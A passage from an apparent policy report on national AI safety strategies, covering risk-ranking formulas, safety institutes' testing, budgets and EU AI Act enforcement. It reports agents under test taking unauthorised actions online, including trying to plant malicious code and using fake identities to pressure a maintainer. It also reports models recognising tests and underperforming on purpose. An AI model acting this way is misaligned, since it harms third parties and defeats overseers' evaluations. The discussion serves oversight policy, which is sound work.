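| AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | 50% | 40% | $40 million |
| Malfunctions in important services | Certain | $100 million | $100 million | 60% | 50% | $30 million |
| AI-assisted biological attack | 0.2% | $100 billion | $200 million | 60% | 20% | $24 million |
| Irreversible loss of control | 0.1% | $200 billion | $200 million | 90% | 5% | $9 million |

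Malfunctions have the lowest expected harm, but they come second because the country's own hospitals and ministries choose the systems and can test them. A biological attack drops to third because a pathogen released elsewhere would probably arrive whatever the country did, although vaccines and good surveillance would reduce the deaths. Loss of control comes last because a government without a frontier developer can do little to prevent it, even though hardly anyone in the country is working on it.

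If new test results led officials to raise the yearly chance of an irreversible loss of control from 0.1% to 0.5%, its expected harm would rise to $1 billion and its V to $45 million. That would move it from last place to first, with every other figure unchanged. Experts' estimates of this probability differ by much more than a factor of five, so anyone who presents such a ranking to ministers should also show how easily it changes.

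Officials can also calculate what would change the ranking. If its probability stays at 0.1%, loss of control would rank above cyberattacks only if national action could prevent more than 22% of the uncovered harm. Few people would believe that a country of five million could do that, so the argument over the ranking is about the probability and the size of the loss.

A strategy can still cover a low-ranked risk. Two officials who follow foreign test results and plan for the sudden withdrawal of a dangerous model might cost $500,000 a year. If their work were worth even a tenth of the $9 million, it would justify that cost.

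The table also does not show which measures work against several risks at once. Suppose that manual backup procedures in hospitals and utilities would deliver half of V for cyberattacks and half of V for malfunctions. They would avert $35 million in losses a year, more than the country could avert with all its possible measures against a biological attack. After ranking the risks, officials should also rank the measures.

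### Australia's priorities and Britain's institute

Australia's safety priorities of July 2026 show what a broad scope looks like. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) lists the five and the minister responsible for each:

- a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harms in advance (communications minister);
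- consultation on a second round of privacy reform (attorney-general);
- AI safety in workplaces, as a topic for an existing forum on AI and employment (employment minister);
- options in consumer law for risks such as AI agents that shop for people and retailers that set prices by surveillance of their customers (assistant minister for competition and Treasury);
- a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (attorney-general).

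None of the five is mainly about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The government said the list wasn't exhaustive and pointed to its AI Safety Institute's work on frontier systems. But the list didn't include the duties for frontier developers that the government proposed four months later, after the intrusion by an OpenAI agent.

Henry Fraser, the legal scholar who had pointed out how old most of these proposals were, wrote in the article IDM republished that they "sit uneasily under the umbrella concept of AI safety". He still wanted the government to keep them. He thinks accountability, transparency and fairness should be central to AI policy, and that the duty of care could anchor the rest because it could apply to many kinds of harm.

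The third step of the method would have required the government to explain its choice. Australia's consultation on high-risk AI had found existing laws inadequate, but the National AI Plan relied on them. In October 2025 the Treasury concluded that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI, yet nine months later consumer risks were a priority. The government may have had good reasons to change its mind about how much the law already covered, but it didn't publish them. In February 2026 it scrapped an expert body that could have helped with the estimates, after spending 15 months setting it up.

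Britain had gone the other way in February 2025, when it renamed its institute. The new name shifted attention from bias to criminals, hostile states and weapons. Taken literally, Australia's five priorities and the British institute's remit barely overlap, although both governments had called their work "safety".

The British change affected one institute and left other regulators' duties alone. Someone denied a loan by a biased system can still rely on equality law. The institute could therefore specialise without leaving major gaps, as long as other bodies did their part. A national strategy has less freedom to specialise, because a risk it leaves out may not be covered elsewhere. The word "security" also gives officials little guidance on accidents, such as a software fault that misdirects ambulances.

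### A narrow or a broad scope

The best reason for a narrow scope is that specialists are scarce. A small country may have a dozen people who can evaluate an AI model, and they will achieve more on two risks than on ten. Work on cyberattacks and biological weapons also requires security clearances and contacts that are useless for privacy reform. Bengio and colleagues similarly limited the 2026 report to emerging risks, because they thought that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and that the UN panel would cover the broader effects. They kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so a narrow scope doesn't have to exclude every social harm.

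A narrow strategy may also last longer. Parties disagree about bias, online speech and the future of work, but they largely agree that AI should not make nerve agents easier to produce. If a strategy includes the disputed subjects, a new government may discard the whole document to get rid of them.

Supporters of a broad scope can reply, as Cassandra Mudgway did in New Zealand, that more familiar harms are already hurting people. Citizens may not support a safety strategy that ignores sexual deepfakes of their children and concentrates on events most of them have never seen. In poorer countries, where AI often works badly in local languages, a strategy that covered only frontier threats would miss much of the damage.

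Different risks can also share a cause. The UN panel describes how chatbots learn to flatter users because people prefer answers that agree with them. This tendency can reinforce a vulnerable teenager's suicidal thoughts, and attackers can exploit it. The panel counts it as a failure of both alignment (making a system act on its designers' intentions) and security. A child-safety regulator and a frontier testing team could therefore spend years studying the same fault separately if they don't talk to each other.

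These arguments are compatible if the strategy has a long list of risks and a short list of funded tasks. The long list would name every serious harm that AI makes more likely or more severe, and the agency responsible for each. Privacy reform would appear there as the attorney-general's job, and the strategy would add nothing to it. The short list would cover only risks with a high V, which usually means that the harm is large, no agency has taken charge of it and the country can do something about it. Deepfakes of children might belong on the short list in a country without a capable online safety regulator, but only on the long list in Australia, which has already made it a crime to share sexually explicit deepfakes without consent.

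### Putting the gravest risks first

Some experts would give severity more weight than the formula does. *Prioritise the greatest risks*, by the law professor Alexander Gillespie, offers New Zealand three principles for a stronger strategy on global AI risk. As the title indicates, he would address the greatest risks first. Ranking the risks in the invented example by size of loss would put irreversible loss of control first and a biological attack second, although these have the two lowest values of V.

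The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the EU's chief scientific advisers, who both advise the European Commission, have added other criteria. Their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The advisers accept that lower-risk uses may advance faster.

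When scoring risks, governments should consider whether the harm can be reversed. If a hospital's triage system is faulty, the hospital can switch it off, compensate the patients and buy a better one, and the government can learn from the mistake. But nobody can recall a pathogen, or a model that its developer has released for anyone to download, and the worst mistakes of this kind may leave nobody in a position to learn from them. Autonomy also matters, because the more an AI agent does without asking, the less time people have to stop it.

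The European advisers also warn against weakening existing legislation. If a government simplifies its AI or privacy law, it increases u, the share of harm that nobody covers, so it should score the affected risks again. It should also rescore affected risks when the UN panel publishes a new brief, since the one on loss of control came out only two months after the main report.

Ranking risks by severity alone ignores what a country can do about them. If New Zealand spent its whole safety budget on preventing loss of control in Californian laboratories, it would probably achieve very little, and its hospitals would be no better prepared. But the formula gives too little weight to severity. It treats a certain loss of $100 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion as equal, though most people would pay more to avoid the second, which could ruin the country.

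A government could deal with both problems by reserving part of the budget for risks that could be catastrophic and irreversible, and dividing the rest according to V. With $25 million a year, the invented country might reserve $5 million for disease surveillance, access to foreign test results and plans for withdrawing a dangerous model. Scientists can help it spend that money well, but they can't determine whether $5 million is the right amount. That depends on how much ordinary protection the public is willing to give up for a slightly smaller chance of disaster, so ministers should defend the figure in parliament.

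## Testing advanced models and funding safety research

A ranking of AI risks depends heavily on what frontier models can do, which changes with every release. A government that doesn't want to rely on the developers' own tests needs people who can check the models, usually in an AI safety institute. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, lists research, testing and guidance as the institutes' three jobs. Research and guidance both depend on testing, because guidance on a model is of little use if nobody outside the company has examined it.

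### Getting access to a model

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into a power company's network. Institutes try to get access to models before release, because afterwards anyone can pay to use them, including the criminals. They also prefer a version without the usual safeguards. If a model refuses to help with hacking, the testers learn that the refusal works, but not what the model could do if somebody found a way around it.

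Most institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to advanced models. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint describes the British institute's relationships with AI companies as voluntary, although the institute got early access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially restricted because of its hacking abilities. The German federal government at first had no access to Mythos, according to *ROUNDUP 2*, a June 2026 report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, even though the model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in some programs. German officials therefore had to prepare for attacks carried out with a model they couldn't examine.

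Voluntary access also makes it awkward for an institute to criticise developers. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that an institute that is too harsh on a company may not get access to that company's next model. A law could compel developers to cooperate, if the country is large enough to enforce it.

Access can also end without warning. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export control decision. In answers reproduced on berthub.eu, the Dutch government confirmed that all users had lost access and that it had received no advance notice. The interruption was temporary, but an institute halfway through testing either model would have had to stop.

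Even a cooperative developer may hand over a model only shortly before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, which would let them start during development, and has recommended METR, a Californian research organisation, for this work. The Mint column questions METR's independence and prefers a government body, because a government can more easily follow a bad result with enforcement. A company could reasonably admit both, since two teams are less likely than one to miss a fault.

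### Choosing the risks and running the tests

An institute can't test a model for everything, and each kind of risk needs different specialists. In a 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute described a chemical and biological team that included machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists. Testing whether a model could help someone attack a power company would require a different team. A country that hires ten people to cover biology, hacking and loss of control will probably get three shallow sets of tests.

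Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, argue that an institute concerned with national security should also look at some specialised models, such as those trained on genomes, which could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. But they warn that defining frontier AI too broadly would overstretch the institute's staff.

For the power company, the testers might build a copy of its network, plant known flaws and give an AI agent the tools a hacker would use. They'd run the test many times with different instructions, because the same agent can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If they give the agent poor tools or vague instructions, they will underestimate what a determined criminal could do with it.

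Testing can itself cause harm. Wählisch describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents that Britain's institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and hadn't actively monitored it. The institute found the problem itself, published an account and set out to change its practices. Wählisch recommends strict limits on outside access, continuous monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents. He also thinks an institute's own security should face as much scrutiny as a developer's.

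Cutting the agent off from the internet would have prevented the incident, but it makes a test less realistic. Short deadlines limit what testers can find in any setting. Let q be the chance that an agent does something dangerous in a single run, and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that the testers never see it is

(1 − q)^n

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of showing a behaviour in any given run, testers will miss it 74% of the time with 300 runs, but only 5% of the time with 3,000. At 100 runs a day, the first test takes three days and the second takes a month. A developer that gives the institute a week therefore limits how rare a fault the testers can reliably find.

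More time doesn't help as much if the model can tell that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those. Only the remaining 10% are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so 3,000 runs are no more useful than 300, and the chance of missing the fault goes back up to 74%. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the fault. A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of its abilities, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

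Testers can make the setting more realistic, examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. Realistic settings often use real websites and data, which is how the British agent could reach a real project. An institute therefore has to balance realism against containment, and a small one without staff to watch its agents around the clock should choose containment.

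### Judging and reporting the results

Suppose the agent breaks into the copied network in 12 runs out of 100, and each run costs $50. Even at this 12% success rate, a criminal who could keep trying would pay about $420 on average for each break-in. The danger is much smaller if the real company notices failed attempts and blocks the attacker after the first few. The testers also need to know what a criminal could do without the model, because the success rate alone isn't enough to judge how worried a minister should be.

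An institute can reduce disputes over a test's results by deciding beforehand what result would count as dangerous. In 2024 CSIS found no international agreement on what makes a model "frontier" or a system "secure", or on the steps of a proper test. It is also much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't, so "we found no dangerous behaviour in four days" is a more accurate report than "the model is safe".

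The institute usually tells the developer first, so that the developer can fix the fault before others exploit it. Britain's institute can't make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model for another test. Wählisch adds that a company can mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded. A customer might then take the mention as a seal of approval. According to the Mint column, strict non-disclosure agreements bind the institute's employees, some of whom privately want more government intervention.

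One remedy would be to agree, before the test begins, to publish a short summary of what the institute examined, how long it had, what access it got and whether it considered the company's response adequate. Attack methods could stay secret. CSIS compares the institutes to the American road safety agency, whose five-star crash ratings let car buyers judge safety without reading an engineering report. A star rating would be premature for AI models, but a hospital choosing between two of them would benefit from a one-page summary.

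Ministers need to know what to do with a bad result. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, and when the institute must bring in regulators or inform the public. Pralle and colleagues fear that developers will share less if confidential findings can reach a regulator, and suggest that the institute might pass on only general findings that don't identify a developer. Both concerns are reasonable. A government could keep routine results confidential but make a written exception for serious and immediate danger, and tell developers about it before they hand over a model. Some developers might still refuse to share their models, but an institute that couldn't warn anyone about an imminent attack would be of little use to the public.

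Politics can also affect what an institute reports. After the American institute lost "safety" from its name in 2025, its mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness. Wählisch recommends stable funding, published research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. In Britain, the AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. These ties give the testers close access to the top of government, but they could also make an embarrassing result harder to publish, so the freedom to publish is especially valuable there.

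### Budgets, staff and powers

The table shows how much the institutes differ. Where a government has announced a multi-year total, the budget column gives the annual average.

| Institute | Founded | Staff | Yearly budget | Access to models | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million, plus a share of £120 million announced in October 2026 | Voluntary, sometimes before release | None |
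| United States | November 2023 | A team within the standards agency NIST | About $10 million | Voluntary | None of its own |
| Canada | November 2024 | An office in the innovation ministry, with outside researchers | CAN$10 million, plus a share of CAN$50 million announced in June 2026 | Agreements with developers and joint tests with partners | None |
| Australia | Announced in late 2025 | A team set up by the industry department | About A$7 million | Voluntary | None yet, though the government has proposed duties for developers |
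| Germany | August 2026 | A core from two federal agencies | Proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million | Voluntary | None, though the two agencies have their own |

The AI Security Institute puts its current funding at £66 million per financial year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the chancellor included it in the Budget. If the institute spends the extra money evenly on top of its current funding, it will have £106 million a year over three years, or £96 million a year over four. A planned biosecurity laboratory has separate funding.

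The *Question Period Note* (2025), a ministerial briefing from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, confirms Canada's original CAN$50 million over five years. If the second CAN$50 million also covers five years, the institute will have CAN$20 million a year while the two overlap. The American figure has the weakest source in the table, the Mint column rather than a budget document.

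Britain therefore spends roughly eight times as much as the United States, even before the new money. But an institute can get access without a large budget. By late 2024 the director of the American institute said all the leading frontier developers had committed to working with it on tests. A developer has good reason to cooperate with its own government, which can cause it trouble in other ways, but less reason to cooperate with Canada's or Australia's.

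The European Commission's AI Office both evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act, so it doesn't depend entirely on developers' goodwill. France formed its national institute from four existing organisations that specialise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, without creating a separate legal entity. This is probably the quickest way to start an institute, provided someone can settle disagreements between the four.

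### Germany's decision of June 2026

Germany endorsed the international statement on AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to found such an institute until 8 June 2026. The public debate over Mythos and possible attacks on German banks had drawn attention to the question. Bitkom, the country's main digital industry association, complained in *Deutsches AI Security Institut auf Weltklasseniveau* (2026) that the government did not know in enough detail what frontier models could do.

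The institute opened in Berlin on 31 August. In a joint statement reported in dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the interior and digital ministries said its job is to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, strengthen the country's resilience, advise the government and work with foreign partners on common standards. It has no regulatory role.

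For now the institute consists of a core from two agencies, with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handling security and the Federal Network Agency handling safety. dpa-AFX notes that the boundary isn't always clear, citing models from Anthropic and OpenAI that broke into real companies' systems during tests. These attacks were accidents, since no criminal ordered them, but the companies had to defend themselves as they would against any hacker. Unless the two agencies agree on who takes such cases, each could leave them to the other.

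The arrangement also puts the institute close to people with enforcement powers. The Federal Network Agency is the centre of Germany's enforcement of the AI Act, and could ask the European Commission to use the Commission's powers against a developer. Pralle and colleagues therefore want a clear separation between the institute and enforcement.

Germans also disagree about which risks the institute should cover. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on frontier models' threats to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and health care as well. The digital ministry has announced a second phase that will cover more subjects, but it has not fully settled which ones. This uncertainty may limit Germany's access to unreleased models,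 since developers will hesitate to show them to an institute that might later turn into something like a regulator.

The argument for a German institute alongside the EU's AI Office is that each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market, so a threat to German banks alone might not qualify. This justifies studying how frontier models could affect German banks, hospitals and power plants. It is a weaker reason to repeat general tests that the AI Office or Britain has already done, especially for a member state with a tenth of Germany's population.

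Much of the public competition was over the institute's location. Saarland offered to cover the rent for a time if the institute came to Saarbrücken, and Munich, Dresden, Darmstadt and Bonn also had supporters. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because the work involves urgent advice to ministries and sometimes classified material. The decision covers only the first phase, so the competition may resume.

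### The Netherlands and the choices of a small country

TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, examined the same question for the Netherlands along four lines: scenarios for AI safety, the rise of institutes abroad, a market consultation, and existing Dutch initiatives. Other countries could copy this design. The scenarios help establish what work the country would need, and the inventory of existing initiatives shows how much of it universities and agencies already do. Without that inventory, a government may found an institute that duplicates a university group's work and hires away its staff.

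The loss of access in June 2026 gave the Dutch another reason to consider the question. An institute couldn't have prevented the American decision, but it could have told ministries which services depended on the two models and which other models were good enough to replace them. A few well-informed people could do this without access to unreleased models.

A small country has roughly four options, and Britain's spending gives an idea of their cost. Britain spends about £1 per inhabitant a year on its institute. That comes to at most £660,000 for each member of the technical staff, which also has to cover computing, grants and all other staff. At the same rate per inhabitant, a country of five million people would have £5 million a year, enough for seven or eight technical staff.

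A national institute with that many people could test one kind of risk well, or several badly. It would also have to persuade developers to make time for it. Singapore shows that a small, rich country can run an institute, but it spends more on its institute than Australia spends on its own.

**A small team that relies on partners' tests** is much cheaper. Three to five people could read foreign results, explain them to ministries and test how models perform in local hospitals and public services. But the partners decide what to share. Pralle and colleagues make the same point about Germany, which will depend on foreign institutes until it has built up its own.

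Several countries could also fund **a shared regional body**. If five countries each contributed £3 million, the total of £15 million would pay for more than 20 technical staff at British costs. The countries would have to agree on where to put the body, which risks to prioritise and who may see secret findings. Germany had trouble agreeing on a location even within one country. The EU's AI Office already does part of this job for member states.

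The last option is **a specialism**, such as testing models in the country's own language. If Iceland tests whether a model's safeguards still work when someone asks for dangerous instructions in Icelandic, it protects its own people and has results to exchange with other institutes.

For most adopter countries, the best choice is a small team that specializes in one area. It costs little, and it could become the core of an institute if the government later decides it needs one. The team should have a written agreement with at least one large institute before the country relies on its findings, since a summit promise to cooperate doesn't oblige anyone to share them.

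### What the international network shares

The international network of AI safety institutes began with the Seoul statement of May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The founders were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Australia joined about a year before it announced an institute, so a country can join before it has one. Germany and Italy signed the statement but weren't among the founders, and Germany now plans for its new institute to join.

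The founding statement committed the members to very little. It said cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests together. CSIS argued that sharing the work would save money because ten institutes wouldn't each have to develop the same test. It also warned that cooperation takes staff time. Regular calls and meetings on three continents could take up a quarter of a four-person team's capacity.

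The network's members published the results of joint model tests and an inventory of risk assessment tools at the Paris summit in February 2025. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on AI-generated content, and the network published an agenda for that research in July 2025. Singapore and Britain lead tests of models in several languages. Canada has contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to these tests, all of which are spoken in Canada though none is an official language. A small country could join the tests by contributing its own language.

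The members now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published a summary of the evaluation methods the members agreed on and the questions still open. Agreement on methods matters a great deal to countries that rely on others' results. If the British and Japanese institutes measure hacking ability differently, a ministry in Nairobi can't tell whether a gap between two models' scores comes from the models or the tests.

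Most of this output consists of methods, research plans and results that anyone can see. Confidential findings about unreleased models are harder to share, because a developer gives them to one government under a particular agreement. Network members shouldn't assume they will hear about a dangerous model before the public does. To get early warnings, they will probably have to negotiate directly with an institute that has access and persuade developers to allow the sharing.

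### Public money for safety research

The science behind current tests of advanced models is still immature. Nobody yet has a reliable way to stop a model from recognising a test, or to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Companies have too little incentive to pay for testing or for research on these problems, so governments can do some of the research in their own institutes and fund more through grants to universities.

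Britain both tests advanced models and funds safety research. Its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. By then, new partners had brought the fund to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller £5 million programme, also run by the institute, with grants of up to £200,000 for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. That is enough for at least 25 projects, most of which would probably support one or two researchers for about a year.

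Britain handles research with intelligence value through a separate body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which it launched in November 2024 to study the effects of AI on national security. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists partners including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the safety institute and two universities. A separate laboratory lets people with security clearance work on secret material without requiring every other researcher to be cleared, but it adds another organisation whose work must be coordinated with the rest.

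These sums are small compared with spending on ordinary AI research. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. That is £400 million a year, about six times the institute's annual budget. Some of it will help with safety, since UKRI's priorities include AI that can explain its results and systems that keep a person involved in decisions. A government could get more safety research at no extra cost by reserving part of such a fund for it.

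Canada focuses mostly on research, which it divides into two streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gives grants for projects that researchers propose themselves. It announced ten projects in June 2025 and two larger collaborations in November, one on AI-generated material in the courts and the other on models that handle dialects badly. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. By late 2025 there were 13 of these, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and autonomous AI agents.

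Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says the institute exists to understand the risks of the most advanced AI systems, but few of the projects it lists are mainly about those risks. Some are about deepfakes or dialect bias, which are real problems that Canadian universities have people to work on. But a grant programme that lets researchers choose their topics will tend to fund what they already study. If ministers want work on loss of control or on models that recognise when they are being tested, they have to ask for it and probably pay for computing as well, because university groups can rarely afford to run a frontier model thousands of times.

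Countries can also contribute to each other's programmes. In July 2025 Canada's institute signed a CAN$1 million partnership with Britain's to fund alignment research. A country that could support only two or three projects alone often gets better value by contributing to a larger foreign programme, because specialists there have already set up a way to choose projects and check results.

### Competing with company pay

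Research money is of limited use without researchers, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45% since 2023, according to figures from the payroll company Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite. Ordinary public salaries can't keep up. Britain pays its institute's staff more than other civil servants, but many who came from AI companies still took a pay cut.

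Besides pay, the institute attracts researchers with early access to some of the most advanced models, priority use of public computing and influence over government policy. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and good researchers like to work with other good researchers. A new institute has none of these attractions at first, so it may need to pay more than Britain does to hire equally good people.

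German law makes this harder because bodies that depend on federal funding generally can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the German agency for radical innovation. The law lets SPRIND itself decide to exceed the pay limit when it has compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry 30% of its yearly federal funding into later years, which would help an institute whose priorities change within months. Bitkom wants a similar exemption from the pay rules.

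Pralle and colleagues stress that SPRIND's freedom comes from the exemptions in its own law rather than from its company form, and they leave open whether a public authority could get the same exemptions. Britain's institute is part of a government department and still pays above the usual rates, so the form may matter less than whether the finance ministry will make an exception. Exceptions also cause friction. A BSI specialist who earns much less than a close colleague may apply for a job like the colleague's, and the government would then pay more without gaining a specialist.

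Hiring from companies also creates conflicts of interest. A tester who owns shares in a developer, or hopes to return to it, has a reason to test its model less strictly. An institute can require staff to declare their shares and bar them from testing a recent employer's models. If it bans staff from working in the industry for years after they leave, many people won't join, so a ban of a few months is more realistic.

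Small countries have to manage with fewer full-time specialists. They can hire university researchers for one or two days a week, pay for doctoral students to spend a year at a foreign institute, and lend civil servants to partners for a few months at a time. Some of the students will stay abroad, but they may still answer their old ministry's questions about new models, which is valuable to a team as small as four people.

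## Rules for developers at home and abroad

An institute can find a dangerous fault in a model, but usually only a contract or a law can make the developer fix it. A government that hosts the developer can require an outside check before release, or block the release. If the company refuses to comply, the courts can act against its offices, bank accounts and directors.

Most governments aren't in that position. When every developer is foreign, a government can direct its own spending, regulate the organisations that use AI on its territory and restrict access to its market. Britain's government has rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch would work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it. If a model runs on servers in Virginia, the Kenyan government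 can at most block access to it from Kenya.

### Six levers, from weakest to strongest

| Lever | Why a developer would comply | If every developer is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Reputation, or fear of stricter rules | Possible, but a small country has little to offer in return |
| Public purchasing | It wants the contract | Works for whatever the state buys |
| Duties on those who deploy AI | Its customers need its help to obey the law | Works on the customers, though the developer may refuse to help |
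| Conditions for selling | It wants the market and fears fines | Works if the market is large or the conditions are cheap to meet |
| Licensing | It can't release the model without permission | Covers local sales only |
| International agreement | Its own government enforces the rules | Reaches development abroad, but only if the host countries join |

King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles, a voluntary agreement, at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which leaves open what share is proportionate. The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. Voluntary arrangements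 can still be valuable, since they give Britain's institute early access to models. They are least reliable when a company would lose its lead over a rival by keeping a promise.

Britain could go further, because Google DeepMind is in London, but it has no general AI statute. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for one, with an independent regulator. Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, has also introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, but it lacks government backing and is unlikely to become law. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that even OpenAI now wants governments to impose mandatory safety requirements on frontier companies. The outlet notes that OpenAI has an interest in this, since a company with billions of dollars can absorb the cost of independent testing more easily than a small competitor. That is a good reason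 to limit such rules to the largest developers, as OpenAI proposes.

Governments can use public purchasing to set safety requirements without passing a new law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that procurement rules can make safety standards a condition of selling to the state. A health ministry could refuse to buy an AI system unless the supplier shares its safety tests, reports faults within a day and gives 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model. If the supplier breaks these terms, the ministry can withhold payment, wherever the company has its headquarters. But the terms protect only the services that the state buys, and they do not bind a criminal who uses the same model to attack a hospital.

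Duties on deployers also cover private companies. A bank regulator can require banks to test an AI system before relying on it, keep records and have a way of working without it. The banks will then press their suppliers for documents they would not otherwise have requested. These duties work well for faults that a bank can find or work around. However, a bank can't repair a fault inside the model, and if no supplier will provide the necessary documents, the duty in effect bans banks from using these systems.

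A government can also set conditions for selling in its market. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires certain foreign providers to have a representative in the country, so the regulator has someone to send orders to. The law has separate provisions for "high-performance" AI, which it defines partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Japan's AI law is gentler. It lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose that a company hasn't complied, but doesn't let it fine private companies.

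Licensing requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, or even before training one. This is a powerful tool for a host government, but an adopter can license only what companies sell locally, and it will struggle to keep out a model that anyone can download. International agreement comes last in the table because it could bind developers where they work, though it would achieve very little if their own governments didn't join.

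### When a developer would rather leave

A developer will usually stay in a country's market if its yearly profit from that country exceeds the yearly cost of meeting the conditions for selling there.

Suppose a developer makes $20 million a year in profit in a small country, and the government requires its own tests and documents, which would cost the developer $30 million. The developer would leave. If the government instead accepted the documents that the developer already prepares for the EU, the cost might fall to $1 million, and the developer would stay. The developer would also stay if ten such countries agreed on one set of tests, because it would pay the $30 million only once to keep $200 million a year in profit.

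The government must also weigh what blocking a model would cost its own users. If the model is worth $400 million a year to them and they have no substitute, the country loses that full amount, and the developer will doubt that ministers would block it. If a rival's model would give users $360 million of that value, the loss is only $40 million. A small country's threat to block a model is therefore more believable when several developers compete for its customers and at least one of them accepts the rules.

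All these figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out some of a developer's motives. A company might leave a profitable market to discourage other countries from copying that market's rules, or accept a loss because leaving would look bad. But the example still shows why a small country should usually adopt the same conditions as a larger market.

### The EU's duties, powers and fines

The EU has about 450 million people, which makes it the obvious market to borrow from. Its AI Act sets duties at two levels. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model:

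- document certain information and give it to the authorities or to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy on copyright;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Under EU law, providers of the most advanced models must also address the "systemic risks" those models may pose, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list is broader than the remit of Britain's institute and covers nearly all the catastrophic risks that a safety strategy would consider.

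These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to the market.

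The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover, the maximum is

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

The two amounts, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while one with €50 million could in principle be fined €15 million, nearly a third of its sales. The largest companies may fear a fine less than losing access to the market. If releasing a model early would bring in an extra €1 billion in profit, a €600 million fine would still leave €400 million, whereas restricting access to the market would remove the profit.

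A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. Meta still has the same legal duties, but the Commission will have to work out for itself whether the company meets them.

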